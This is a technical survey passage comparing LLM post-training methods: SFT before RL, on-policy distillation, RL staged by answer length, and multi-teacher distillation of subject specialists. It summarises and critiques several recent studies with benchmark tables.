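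### What the correction leaves open

None of Limozin and colleagues' runs applied RL directly to the base model, so their results compare ways of combining SFT with RL but don't test whether SFT is worth including. The nearest comparison is with Yan and colleagues' RL-only run, which scored 45.5 on the same six mathematics benchmarks. That is 2.7 points below that team's own SFT-then-RL run but 11.5 below the corrected one, so the correction probably also strengthens the case for SFT before RL. But the two teams' setups differ, and the RL-only model never saw R1's solutions.

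Outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 is still higher than the 59.9 for SFT-then-RL. Most of the difference comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and SFT-then-RL 40.6. A longer LUFFY run that isn't in Limozin and colleagues' table also scored higher than SFT-then-RL, with an average of 61.8 and a GPQA Diamond score of 49.0.

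A plausible reason mixed methods do better here is that training on one subject's solutions for a whole stage may damage other knowledge in a way that RL only partly repairs. After SFT on mathematics alone, the model scored 24.6 on GPQA, no better than guessing among four options. RL then raised its score to 40.6, almost the same as that of Yan and colleagues' RL-only model.

Limozin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained them only on mathematics. They also couldn't check the SFT settings behind HPT. They point out that mixed training might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of the original papers tried.

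They did not test BRIDGE either. Chen and colleagues trained their models in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug can't explain BRIDGE's lead over SFT-then-RL. The low learning rate might explain it, if Chen and colleagues also used that rate for the SFT stage. A rerun with a tuned SFT stage and more test problems would settle this.

### Mixing from pre-training onward

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether training needs separate stages. They use MaxRL, an RL algorithm whose updates have the same form as SFT. The model samples 16 answers to a prompt. Wrong answers get a weight of zero, and each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the share of answers that are correct. If two of the 16 are correct, each gets a weight of 8, and if eight are correct, each gets a weight of 2. The weights add up to 16 in both cases, so a hard problem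 counts as much as an easy one if the model solves it at least once.

MaxRL in this form is a weighted SFT loss on the model's own correct answers, so one program can train on those answers, worked solutions and ordinary text in the same batch. Separate stages are a special case in which each batch contains only one kind of data. But unlike GRPO, this form of MaxRL never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer, so the results may not apply to the GRPO pipelines described above.

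In the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. The task was to work out from clues which floor of a building each person lives on. The researchers also had 510 million tokens of worked solutions, and the RL problems required combining the steps in those solutions in new ways.

The staged models finished pre-training, trained on the worked solutions for one, two or four passes, and then went through RL. The middle stage amounts to SFT because the loss covers only the solutions, though the paper calls it midtraining. The unified models trained on the worked solutions during the last fifth of pre-training and, in most runs, again during RL.

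The best unified models were more accurate than the best staged ones after equal numbers of RL updates, including on puzzles larger than any in training. With equal compute, unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest budgets on puzzles of the sizes used in RL, and staged training was more accurate in between. On the larger puzzles, unified training was more accurate at almost every compute budget.

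Some of this advantage may come from the number of attempts. Song and colleagues tried 25 combinations of mixing in pre-training and RL, plus five with mixing only in pre-training, but only six staged versions. The best of 30 will tend to beat the best of six even if the two approaches are equally good.

Adding more worked solutions to pre-training helped fairly consistently, but adding them to RL helped less reliably, so the experiment is stronger evidence for introducing them early than for mixing them into RL.

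Mixing had a clearer effect on what the models retained. Before RL, the unified models did about as well as a model trained only on ordinary text, both at predicting such text and on general benchmarks. Even the staged model that retained the most did noticeably worse on both.

In a second experiment, with more realistic data, Song and colleagues used RL to train a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics problems. They added a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning to each batch, with a target of up to 5% of the tokens. Accuracy in mathematics fell only slightly as the share of mixed data grew. Models trained with more mixed data were better at predicting that kind of text and generally better at science questions, but less accurate at coding. Stopping the mixing halfway through recovered some of the coding accuracy.

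The team then trained these models for 4,000 more steps of RL on coding, with no mixing. The unified models started with lower coding accuracy than the staged one but finished ahead of it on both coding tests, and the model with 5% mixed data did best. The team matched the runs by number of updates rather than total compute. Each model also had at most slightly more than a thousandth of R1's parameters, so the result may not hold for large reasoning models.

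## Controlled tests of SFT before RL and of RL split into stages

Limozin and colleagues' reruns support doing SFT before RL. They leave open how long the SFT stage should be, whether another method would prepare a model better, and how to arrange the RL that follows. Several teams have tested these choices by changing one stage and keeping most of the others fixed. Models trained on more SFT data were usually stronger after RL. In one study, a short stage of on-policy distillation prepared models for RL better than a short stage of SFT. Starting RL with a tight limit on answer length raised one model's later score but also added training. Few of these tests kept total compute equal.

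### How much of a better start survives RL

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested whether RL evens out differences between SFT models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of R1's solutions, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and then ran mathematics RL on the models from the fifth and seventh datasets. On AIME 2024, RL reduced the lead of the model from the seventh dataset from 6.6 points to 1.6.

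The gap doesn't always narrow like this. DeepSeek's R1-Distill is an SFT version of the same base model, and Nvidia had earlier trained it with RL to produce AceReason 1.0. For AceReason 1.1, Liu and colleagues applied what they describe as the same RL method and data to their own strongest SFT model. The table gives the scores of both SFT models before and after RL.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill | Nvidia's SFT model | Lead before RL | AceReason 1.0 | AceReason 1.1 | Lead after RL |
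|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 62.0 | 6.5 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 9.4 | 53.6 | 64.8 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 26.3 | 31.1 | 4.8 | 33.9 | 42.9 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 | 48.8 | 11.2 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 44.1 | 52.1 | 8.0 |

RL roughly halved the lead on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench v5, but the lead grew on AIME 2025 and nearly doubled on HMMT. Results on the newer contests are probably more reliable, because models are less likely to have seen their problems in earlier training.

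Liu and colleagues suggest that RL can't close the gap between two SFT models that differ greatly in quality, but this doesn't fully explain their results. Two models with similar scores can also respond differently to the same RL. The model from the fifth dataset was about as good at mathematics as R1-Distill before RL, but after RL it came closer to the strongest model on AIME 2025 than R1-Distill did. Its training problems came from the same collection as the strongest model's, which may have helped.

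RL settings can matter as much as the SFT model. Liu and colleagues ran RL from their strongest SFT model at different sampling temperatures, which control how varied the rollouts are. By the end of the second RL stage, the model scored 52.4 on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6 and 56.8 at 0.85. If each SFT model has its own best temperature, comparing them at a single temperature could favor one by accident.

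### When to switch from SFT to RL

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, varied the length of the SFT stage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 solutions from DeepSeek's models and started RL from checkpoints saved along the way. To estimate the highest score each RL run could reach, they fitted a curve to its scores:

$$P(x) = P_0 + \frac{A - P_0}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}.$$

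Here $x$ is the compute spent on RL, $P_0$ is the score when RL begins, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1 and a run stops at twice $C$, the model has made two-thirds of the predicted gain, and the remaining third is extrapolated.

The estimated ceiling was 81.1 when RL began after 69.8 exaFLOPs of SFT (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations) and 85.7 when it began after 1,047.6 exaFLOPs. By then, the loss on held-out solutions had stopped falling. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend training with SFT until that loss is within 2% of its minimum. Continuing SFT until the loss had risen by 10% or more did harm, and on a dataset of 102,000 easy problems it sharply reduced what RL could add.

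The later switch used 15 times as much SFT compute as the earlier one. The result is good evidence that a long SFT stage raises the score RL can eventually reach, but a developer with a fixed budget might do better to use some of that compute for RL. The estimates also depend heavily on the RL method. With a simpler version of RL and fewer prompts, the estimated ceiling after a saturated SFT stage was 78.1, a drop of 7.6 points, which is larger than the 4.6-point difference between switching early and switching late. The test set is also fairly easy, since 1,317 of its 2,157 problems come from GSM8K.

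Ding and colleagues also report measured scores for Llama 3.2 3B, with RL limited to 200 steps. Each RL run in the table started from the SFT checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

| SFT data | Lowest held-out loss | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected examples | 0.70 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000 easy examples | 0.59 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| 102,000 examples of mixed difficulty | 0.54 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
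| 102,000 hard examples | 0.50 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 examples | 0.40 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

RL applied directly to the base model left its score at about 2, as expected for a model that almost never succeeds, since most of its groups are empty and give RL nothing to learn from. SFT produced nearly all the improvement, and RL added between 0.9 and 3.0 points. RL's gain was largest after SFT on the largest dataset, so more SFT did not reduce the benefit of RL here.

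The held-out loss predicted the final ranking of all five models. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could choose between SFT datasets without running RL on each. Most of the correlation comes from dataset size, but the loss also correctly ranked the models trained on the three datasets of 102,000 examples.

Aphale and Liu, by contrast, found that more SFT could make a model worse after RL. They repeated the same 5,000 problems up to 5.8 times, while Ding and colleagues had 889,000 different examples. Repetition probably causes the harm by making a model's answers too similar, and new examples delay it. In Nvidia's runs, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until the fifth or sixth pass over the SFT data, but they measured it before RL and didn't compare RL runs started from different passes. Their result therefore doesn't show that five passes make the best starting point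 for RL.

### On-policy distillation as the first stage

On-policy distillation might prepare a model for RL better than SFT does because, like RL, it trains the model on its own answers. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They trained one copy of the student with SFT on the teacher's correct solutions and another with on-policy distillation, each for at most 250 steps of 64 prompts. They then ran the same 260 steps of RLVR from several checkpoints of each copy.

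Before RLVR, the distilled and SFT checkpoints had similar accuracy, with the SFT checkpoints slightly ahead on average. After RLVR, the distilled models averaged between 38.5% and 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, while the SFT models averaged between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT models had stopped improving by about step 100, but the distilled models were still improving at step 260.

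According to the paper's method section, the two copies shared only prompts, which contradicts a caption stating that they trained on the same trajectories (written solutions). For each prompt, SFT used one solution written by the teacher, while distillation used four answers written by the student, with the teacher scoring every token. The distilled copy trained on four times as many answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of answers from the effect of who wrote them.

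The SFT stage may also have been too weak. Its learning rate was $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of the rate Limozin and colleagues used and a tenth of the rate Acikgoz and colleagues used for SFT in another experiment. The two copies started RLVR with about the same score, so a lower starting score can't explain why the SFT copy did worse. But a well-tuned SFT stage would have given that copy a higher starting score, and the comparison doesn't show whether distillation would still do better.

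The result recurred on other models. Distilled versions of Qwen3-1.7B finished at about 27%, compared with 23% to 26% for the SFT versions, and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B finished about 2 points ahead. Those distilled models were already ahead before RLVR, so they are weaker evidence that distillation made RLVR itself more effective. The ranges come from different checkpoints, not repeated runs, so they don't show how much chance contributed.

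Some SFT checkpoints had higher entropy than the distilled ones before RLVR but still performed worse after it. Distillation may help by leaving a model's answers more varied, giving RL a wider range of answers to reinforce, but these results don't support a simple version of that explanation.

The best final score came from the checkpoint after only 50 steps of distillation, when the student's accuracy peaked. Later checkpoints matched the teacher's probabilities more closely but were less accurate, and RLVR recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

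The order of the stages mattered even more. When Acikgoz and colleagues put RLVR first, it raised the student to 38.5%, close to the teacher's 42.1%. Distillation from that teacher then lowered the student to 28.4%. The distillation loss rewards agreement with the teacher, not correct answers, so distillation can replace a method that works for the student with one the student can't yet carry out. A developer who wants to distill after RL probably needs a teacher that is clearly better than the student.

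They also alternated two stages over several rounds, which few other studies have done. Qwen3-1.7B went through four rounds, each with 200 steps of SFT followed by a short stage of distillation. With the same teacher in every round, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 19.5% after the first round to 16.6% after the fourth. With a stronger teacher in each round, it ended at 21.4%. But on all seven benchmarks, even the best repeated schedule finished 0.9 points below a single 200-step stage of distillation, despite much more training. This is only weak evidence against alternating, because each schedule had one run, many answers hit the length limit, and the student was not trained with RL.

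### Whether SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

A common argument for adding RL is that its improvements carry over to new kinds of tasks, while SFT mainly helps with tasks like those in training. This argument comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that such comparisons usually give RL far more data, because RL samples several answers to each prompt while SFT often gets one.

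The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense. During RL, the model sampled eight answers per problem. The answers used for SFT came either from Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model.

| Training | Answers used | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
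| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,600 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 14,500 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT was clearly worse than RL when it used one answer per problem, but SFT on the RL model's answers did as well as RL when it used as many answers. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points over RL is too small to matter, since the team trained each version only once. Results on Qwen3-8B-Base were similar, with 42.5 for RL and 42.1 for SFT on the RL model's answers.

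This is strong evidence that SFT doesn't inevitably memorize. But getting the answers that made SFT work required running RL first. When the same number of answers came from Qwen3-14B, the score was 7 points lower. RL therefore contributed something that the larger model's solutions didn't, and SFT could pass it on, much as R1's second SFT stage passed on what an earlier version had learned. The experiment doesn't give developers a reason to skip RL if they don't already have an RL-trained model.

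The number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training. When Hou and colleagues kept compute roughly fixed but repeated a smaller set of answers, scores outside mathematics fell. They think larger sets help by including rare ways of solving problems. Using a language model to label the solutions in the RL model's data, they counted 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight.

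About 71% of the answers in the largest SFT sets were wrong. The team included them to match what RL had sampled, and SFT trained the model to reproduce them. Scores were still higher than when SFT used only the correct answers. Two language models checked a sample of the wrong answers and judged the reasoning entirely or mostly correct in 82% to 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones barely changed the score, from 43.7 to 43.4.

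Some of the gap between RL and SFT in the smaller comparison probably has little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below random guessing, so it was probably giving answers in a format the scoring program couldn't parse. Scores on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same test, follow the same pattern. Without these two tests, RL still generalized better, averaging 44.7 against 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, but its lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

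### When RL makes new problems solvable

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or just makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, is a useful test. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72%. If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@128, it has mostly made existing successes more frequent.

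Developers rarely know everything in a base model's training data, which makes the question hard to settle with ordinary models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) avoided this problem by using models trained from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

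On problems of the lengths covered in pre-training, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved. RL therefore extended what the model could do only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were hard for the model but within its reach.

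The model also needed some exposure to a setting in pre-training before RL could improve its performance there. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models mostly on problems about one setting, with a small share of very simple problems about a second. When that share was 0.1% or less, RL didn't transfer the model's skills to the second setting. With 1%, RL improved performance there even on problems with 20 operations.

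Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the tasks they tested. Studies that find no gain in pass@128 mostly use ordinary mathematics and code, which pre-training covers well, while studies that find large gains use unusual artificial tasks. Nvidia's results fall in between. The improvement from RL on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 at 128, but on LiveCodeBench v6 it was still 5 points at 128. Liu and colleagues give another reason for the difference: AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with many attempts can sometimes guess one, while a program that passes every test is almost impossible to guess.

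Zhang and colleagues also added a stage between pre-training and RL, known as mid-training. It used the same next-token objective as pre-training but narrower data, close in difficulty to the RL problems. The data were worked solutions, so the stage resembles SFT. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Matching compute makes this a cleaner test of a preparatory stage than most, but the models were tiny and the task was artificial, so the size of the gain may differ in large models.

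### RL in stages by answer length

Sampling uses much of the compute in RL, and long answers take more compute to sample than short ones. Some developers therefore start RL with a low limit on answer length and raise it in later stages. According to Liu and colleagues, this approach began with DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 2025.

The saving comes from answers that would have run past the limit. Suppose 70% of a model's answers average 4,000 tokens and the other 30% would each run to 12,000. A limit of 8,000 reduces the overall average from 6,400 tokens to 5,200, or about 19% fewer tokens to sample. The saving in time can be larger, because in a standard setup an RL step can't finish until the longest answer does.

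AceReason 1.1 went through six RL stages. The first three used mathematics problems, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens. The next two used programming problems, at 24,000 and 32,000, and the last returned to mathematics at 32,000. The first stage used relatively simple problems, while the third kept only about 2,500 hard ones.

Over the first 1,200 steps, the short limit lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6, and its average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. The score then rose to 56.7 in the second stage. A copy that skipped the first stage and started with a limit of 16,000 tokens leveled off at 51.8.

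The first stage raised the later score by 4.9 points but added 1,200 steps. This experiment doesn't show that staging saves compute, since Liu and colleagues don't compare how much compute the two runs used in total or needed to reach the same score. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the copy without the first stage had stopped improving, and extending the first stage to 2,300 steps lowered the later AIME 2025 score to 54.8.

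Liu and colleagues think the limit forces the model to reason more concisely. R1 wrote the SFT solutions, and they may be too long and complex for a model about a hundredth of its size to imitate well. Once the model has learned to reason concisely, it can use a higher limit for harder problems. This is plausible, but the first stage also had easier problems, and no run used those problems with the higher limit, so the gain could come from either change.

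Developers also have to decide whether to count answers that hit the token limit as wrong or leave them out of the update. Leaving them out helped AceReason in the first stage, which began with about 30% of answers over the limit. The benefit shrank at a limit of 16,000 tokens and disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, counting them as wrong gave an AIME 2025 score of 63.5, compared with 62.3 for leaving them out.

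Skywork-OR1, another reasoning model trained in stages, gained no clear benefit from leaving out overlong answers at 8,000 tokens. The two models were trained from different SFT models. Counting overlong answers as wrong would have done less harm to Skywork-OR1 if it produced fewer of them, or if more of them would have been wrong anyway. Whether to leave them out may therefore depend on the model and the stage of training.

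AceReason's stages were also split by subject, and training on mathematics also improved its coding. After RL on mathematics alone, the model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 had risen from 48.8 to 53.5, more than half of the total gain to 57.2. Liu and colleagues put mathematics first because rewards for code are less reliable. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct program can fail a faulty test. They found RL on code more stable after RL on mathematics, but they give no scores for a run that mixed the two subjects from the start.

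## Specialist models trained separately and merged

AceReason 1.1 learned mathematics and code in successive RL stages. In 2026, many developers of large models instead trained a separate specialist for each subject and then combined them into one student model. The most common method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which the student writes answers and the specialist for the subject scores every token. On a 30-billion-parameter model, MOPD came slightly closer to the specialists' scores than a single RL run over all subjects did. On smaller models with carefully tuned baselines, it had no clear advantage. Specialists are also easier for large organizations to develop, which may be as important a reason for their spread as the scores.

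### Gains in one subject, losses in another

Skills learned in one stage can disappear in the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained one model on mathematics, search, e-commerce tasks and instruction following, in that order. The table shows its score on one test per subject after each stage.

| Latest training | Mathematics: AIME 2026 | Search: NQ | E-commerce: τ³-Retail | Instructions: IFEval |
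|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

E-commerce training erased almost everything the model had gained in mathematics and search. But some of the search skill must have survived, because the search score more than doubled during the instruction-following stage, which wasn't about search. The search and e-commerce stages each began with SFT on successful examples of tool use, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss came from RL.

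Xu (2026) lists similar trade-offs from other training runs. RL on mathematics can hurt open-ended writing, RL on human preferences can weaken strict instruction following, and RL on tool use can lower science scores.

A developer can avoid the problem of ordering subjects by training on all of them in one RL run, known as mixed RL. But each subject then gets only a small part of each batch, a difficulty Nvidia describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia's mixed RL stage used 512 prompts per batch across about 15 areas, from office work to safety, so an equal split would have given each area about 34 prompts.

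### How MOPD works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. (The first author is not the Ma who developed ReLIFT.) It has three stages:

1. The developer runs SFT on a base model with examples from every subject.
2. Separate copies of the resulting checkpoint go through RL, one for each subject. Each copy can have its own reward, algorithm and settings.
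3. Another copy of the same checkpoint becomes the student. It answers prompts from all the subjects, and the specialist for each prompt's subject scores the answer.

Each token's score is the log of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's, as is usual in on-policy distillation. Ma and colleagues limit the score to between −5 and 5, so a token that is a million times less likely under the specialist than under the student has no more effect than one that is about 148 times less likely.

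Only one specialist scores each answer. A mathematics specialist that has become bad at following instructions therefore does little harm, because it scores only mathematics answers. Scoring also adds little time, since the specialists can process finished answers while the student generates others.

In this design, the specialists learn from rewards. The student goes through SFT and learns from the specialists by distillation, but it never goes through RL with a checked reward.

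### The comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining subjects on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. Every method started from the same SFT checkpoint and covered mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. In the sequential run, the model trained on instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering.

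Two of the methods merge the specialists' weights without further training. One takes their average. The other, task arithmetic, adds the changes that each specialist made to the shared checkpoint $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_d c_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_0).$$

The developer chooses the coefficients $c_d$. Averaging three specialists sets each coefficient to 1/3, so it keeps only a third of each one's weight changes unless those changes overlap.

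The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the SFT checkpoint and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three subjects.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 93.7% |
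| Mixed RL | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 85.7% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82.4% |
| RL by subject in sequence | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 77.5% |
| Averaged weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 32.8% |

MOPD's lead over mixed RL is smaller than it appears in the last column. Averaged by subject, MOPD leads by 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. In software engineering, it solved 8 more of the benchmark's 500 problems than mixed RL did, with one attempt per problem, and this lead accounts for more than 60% of the difference in the last column. Ma and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so a second run could plausibly reverse the order.

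The evidence against training on one subject after another is stronger. The model trained this way closed 98% of the gap in instruction following, its first subject, but only 57% in mathematics, where its accuracy fell during the software stage. The team tried only one order of subjects. MOPD also had the most even results, closing 91% to 95% of the gap in each subject, while SFT on the specialists' answers closed 101% in instruction following and 65% in software engineering.

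In a second round, the team trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the finished student and distilled them back into it, which raised the share of the gap closed from 93.7% to 98.6%. The team didn't run a second round for the other methods.

With the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the student matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with the specialist's 93.9%. Ma and colleagues compare the trained student only with the starting student and the specialists, so the result shows that MOPD works at this size but not that it works better than mixed RL.

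MOPD aims to make the student match each specialist, but a developer can also aim further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a form of RL in which the reward and the drift penalty have equal weight. If the reward is the log of the specialist's probability, $\pi_T$, over the reference model's, giving it a weight of $\lambda$ changes the best policy to

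$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the formula reproduces the specialist. Suppose RL raised the specialist's use of a method from 20% of answers to 40%. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, the student would use the method in about 52% of its answers, according to the formula. The student exaggerates the specialist's change, as the Olmo 3 models exaggerated the difference between their two teachers, so it could also exaggerate unwanted habits.

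### Counting the specialists' training

Ma and colleagues describe MOPD as much more sample-efficient than mixed RL. MOPD reached its best level in instruction following after about 25,000 answers and in software engineering after about 30,000, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each.

Those figures leave out the specialists' own RL, which took about 175,000 answers for mathematics, 175,000 for instruction following and 150,000 for software, or 500,000 in total. Software prompts made up 30% of each MOPD batch, so reaching 30,000 of them took about 100,000 answers across all subjects. The whole procedure therefore used about 600,000 answers, compared with roughly 500,000 for mixed RL. The comparison doesn't show what mixed RL would have gained from another 100,000 answers.

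SFT on the specialists' answers and weight merging use the same specialists, so leaving out the compute used to train them is fairer in those comparisons. A developer with enough hardware can also train all the specialists at the same time and finish sooner than with one long run, even if the total compute is higher.

### A comparison with tuned baselines

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, October 2026), from Apple and Duke University, reported a more tightly controlled test. The team used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of specialists, one covering mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covering three kinds of agent task. They tuned the learning rate separately for each distillation method and trained each version three times.

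The table averages the results over all eight combinations of model and specialist set. The last column shows the average change, in points, from the starting model on subjects that no specialist had trained on.

| Method | Share of specialists' gains recovered | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | 98.6% | −1.1 |
| MOPD | 97.4% | −2.5 |
| SFT on the specialists' correct answers | 97.0% | −3.6 |
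| Merged weights | 92.3% | −2.7 |

Mixed RL needed no specialists and had the best average in both columns. It recovered more than MOPD in five of the eight combinations and less in the other three, which all involved the two smallest models. This comparison matters most for deciding whether to train specialists at all, and it doesn't support the idea that mixed RL generally sacrifices one subject for another.

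SFT recovered almost as much as MOPD with far less training time. On the 8-billion-parameter model, MOPD took 383 GPU-hours with one set of specialists and 416 with the other, while SFT took 26 and 18. The SFT figures exclude the time the specialists spent generating the training examples, but the developer needs to generate these only once and can reuse them in many training runs. On average, MOPD reduced performance in other subjects less than SFT did, though not in every case.

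Xie and colleagues made SFT competitive by using a learning rate about five times as high as the one that suited MOPD and by training it only on answers that were correct or completed the task. Filtering out failed answers raised SFT's recovery by about 7 percentage points but MOPD's by less than 2.

They then reran four published comparisons with stronger SFT baselines, and on-policy distillation's lead shrank in all four. It fell from 5.5 points to 0.5 in *Open-MOPD*, the only one with several specialists, and from 34.3 points to 2.8 in *TCOD*, which distills one larger teacher. Limozin and colleagues had found the same weakness in the evidence for mixed training.

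Xie and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ma and colleagues give no learning rate for their SFT baseline and don't say whether they removed failed answers, so the baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. But Xie and colleagues combined only three specialists at a time, on fairly small models. Mixed RL could still fall behind with ten or more subjects, as Nvidia suggests.

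### When the teacher and the student are too different

A stronger teacher can make MOPD worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's average on the two AIME contests fell from 58.4 to 48.6, slightly below the SFT checkpoint's. In a version of MOPD that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, the average fell below 1. When training began, the larger model's probabilities differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did. The student was generating text that the larger model would rarely generate, and a model's next-token probabilities are unreliable on such text.

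Nvidia had a similar problem with *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. It trained the model with SFT and mixed RL, then distilled more than ten specialists into it over two rounds. Different groups had developed many of the specialists in parallel with their own SFT data, and MOPD combined them poorly. Nvidia therefore added a short SFT warmup in which the student trained on the specialists' data. The table shows scores with and without the warmup.

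| Test | Before MOPD | MOPD | Warmup, then MOPD | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work: GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Web research: BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Expert questions: HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Nvidia attributes the improvement to better scoring, since the student's answers look more like the specialists' after the warmup. But the table has no scores for the student after the warmup alone. SFT may have taught the student much of the office and research work directly, in which case the result is partly evidence for SFT.

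The warmup barely helped on HLE, where the student closed only 17% of the gap to the specialist, compared with 88% on software repair. The reasoning specialist had a further SFT stage of 40 billion tokens, mostly solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that the student had never seen. Nvidia thinks the student rarely writes that kind of reasoning, so the specialist has little to reinforce. GRPO has the same limit when a group contains no correct answer.

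SFT doesn't have this limit, but it can lower performance in other subjects more than MOPD does. When Xie and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter specialists into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, SFT recovered 93% and 99% of the gains with the two specialist sets, and MOPD recovered 77% and 73%. But the student lost 9 and 15 points in other subjects with SFT, compared with 2 and 3 with MOPD.

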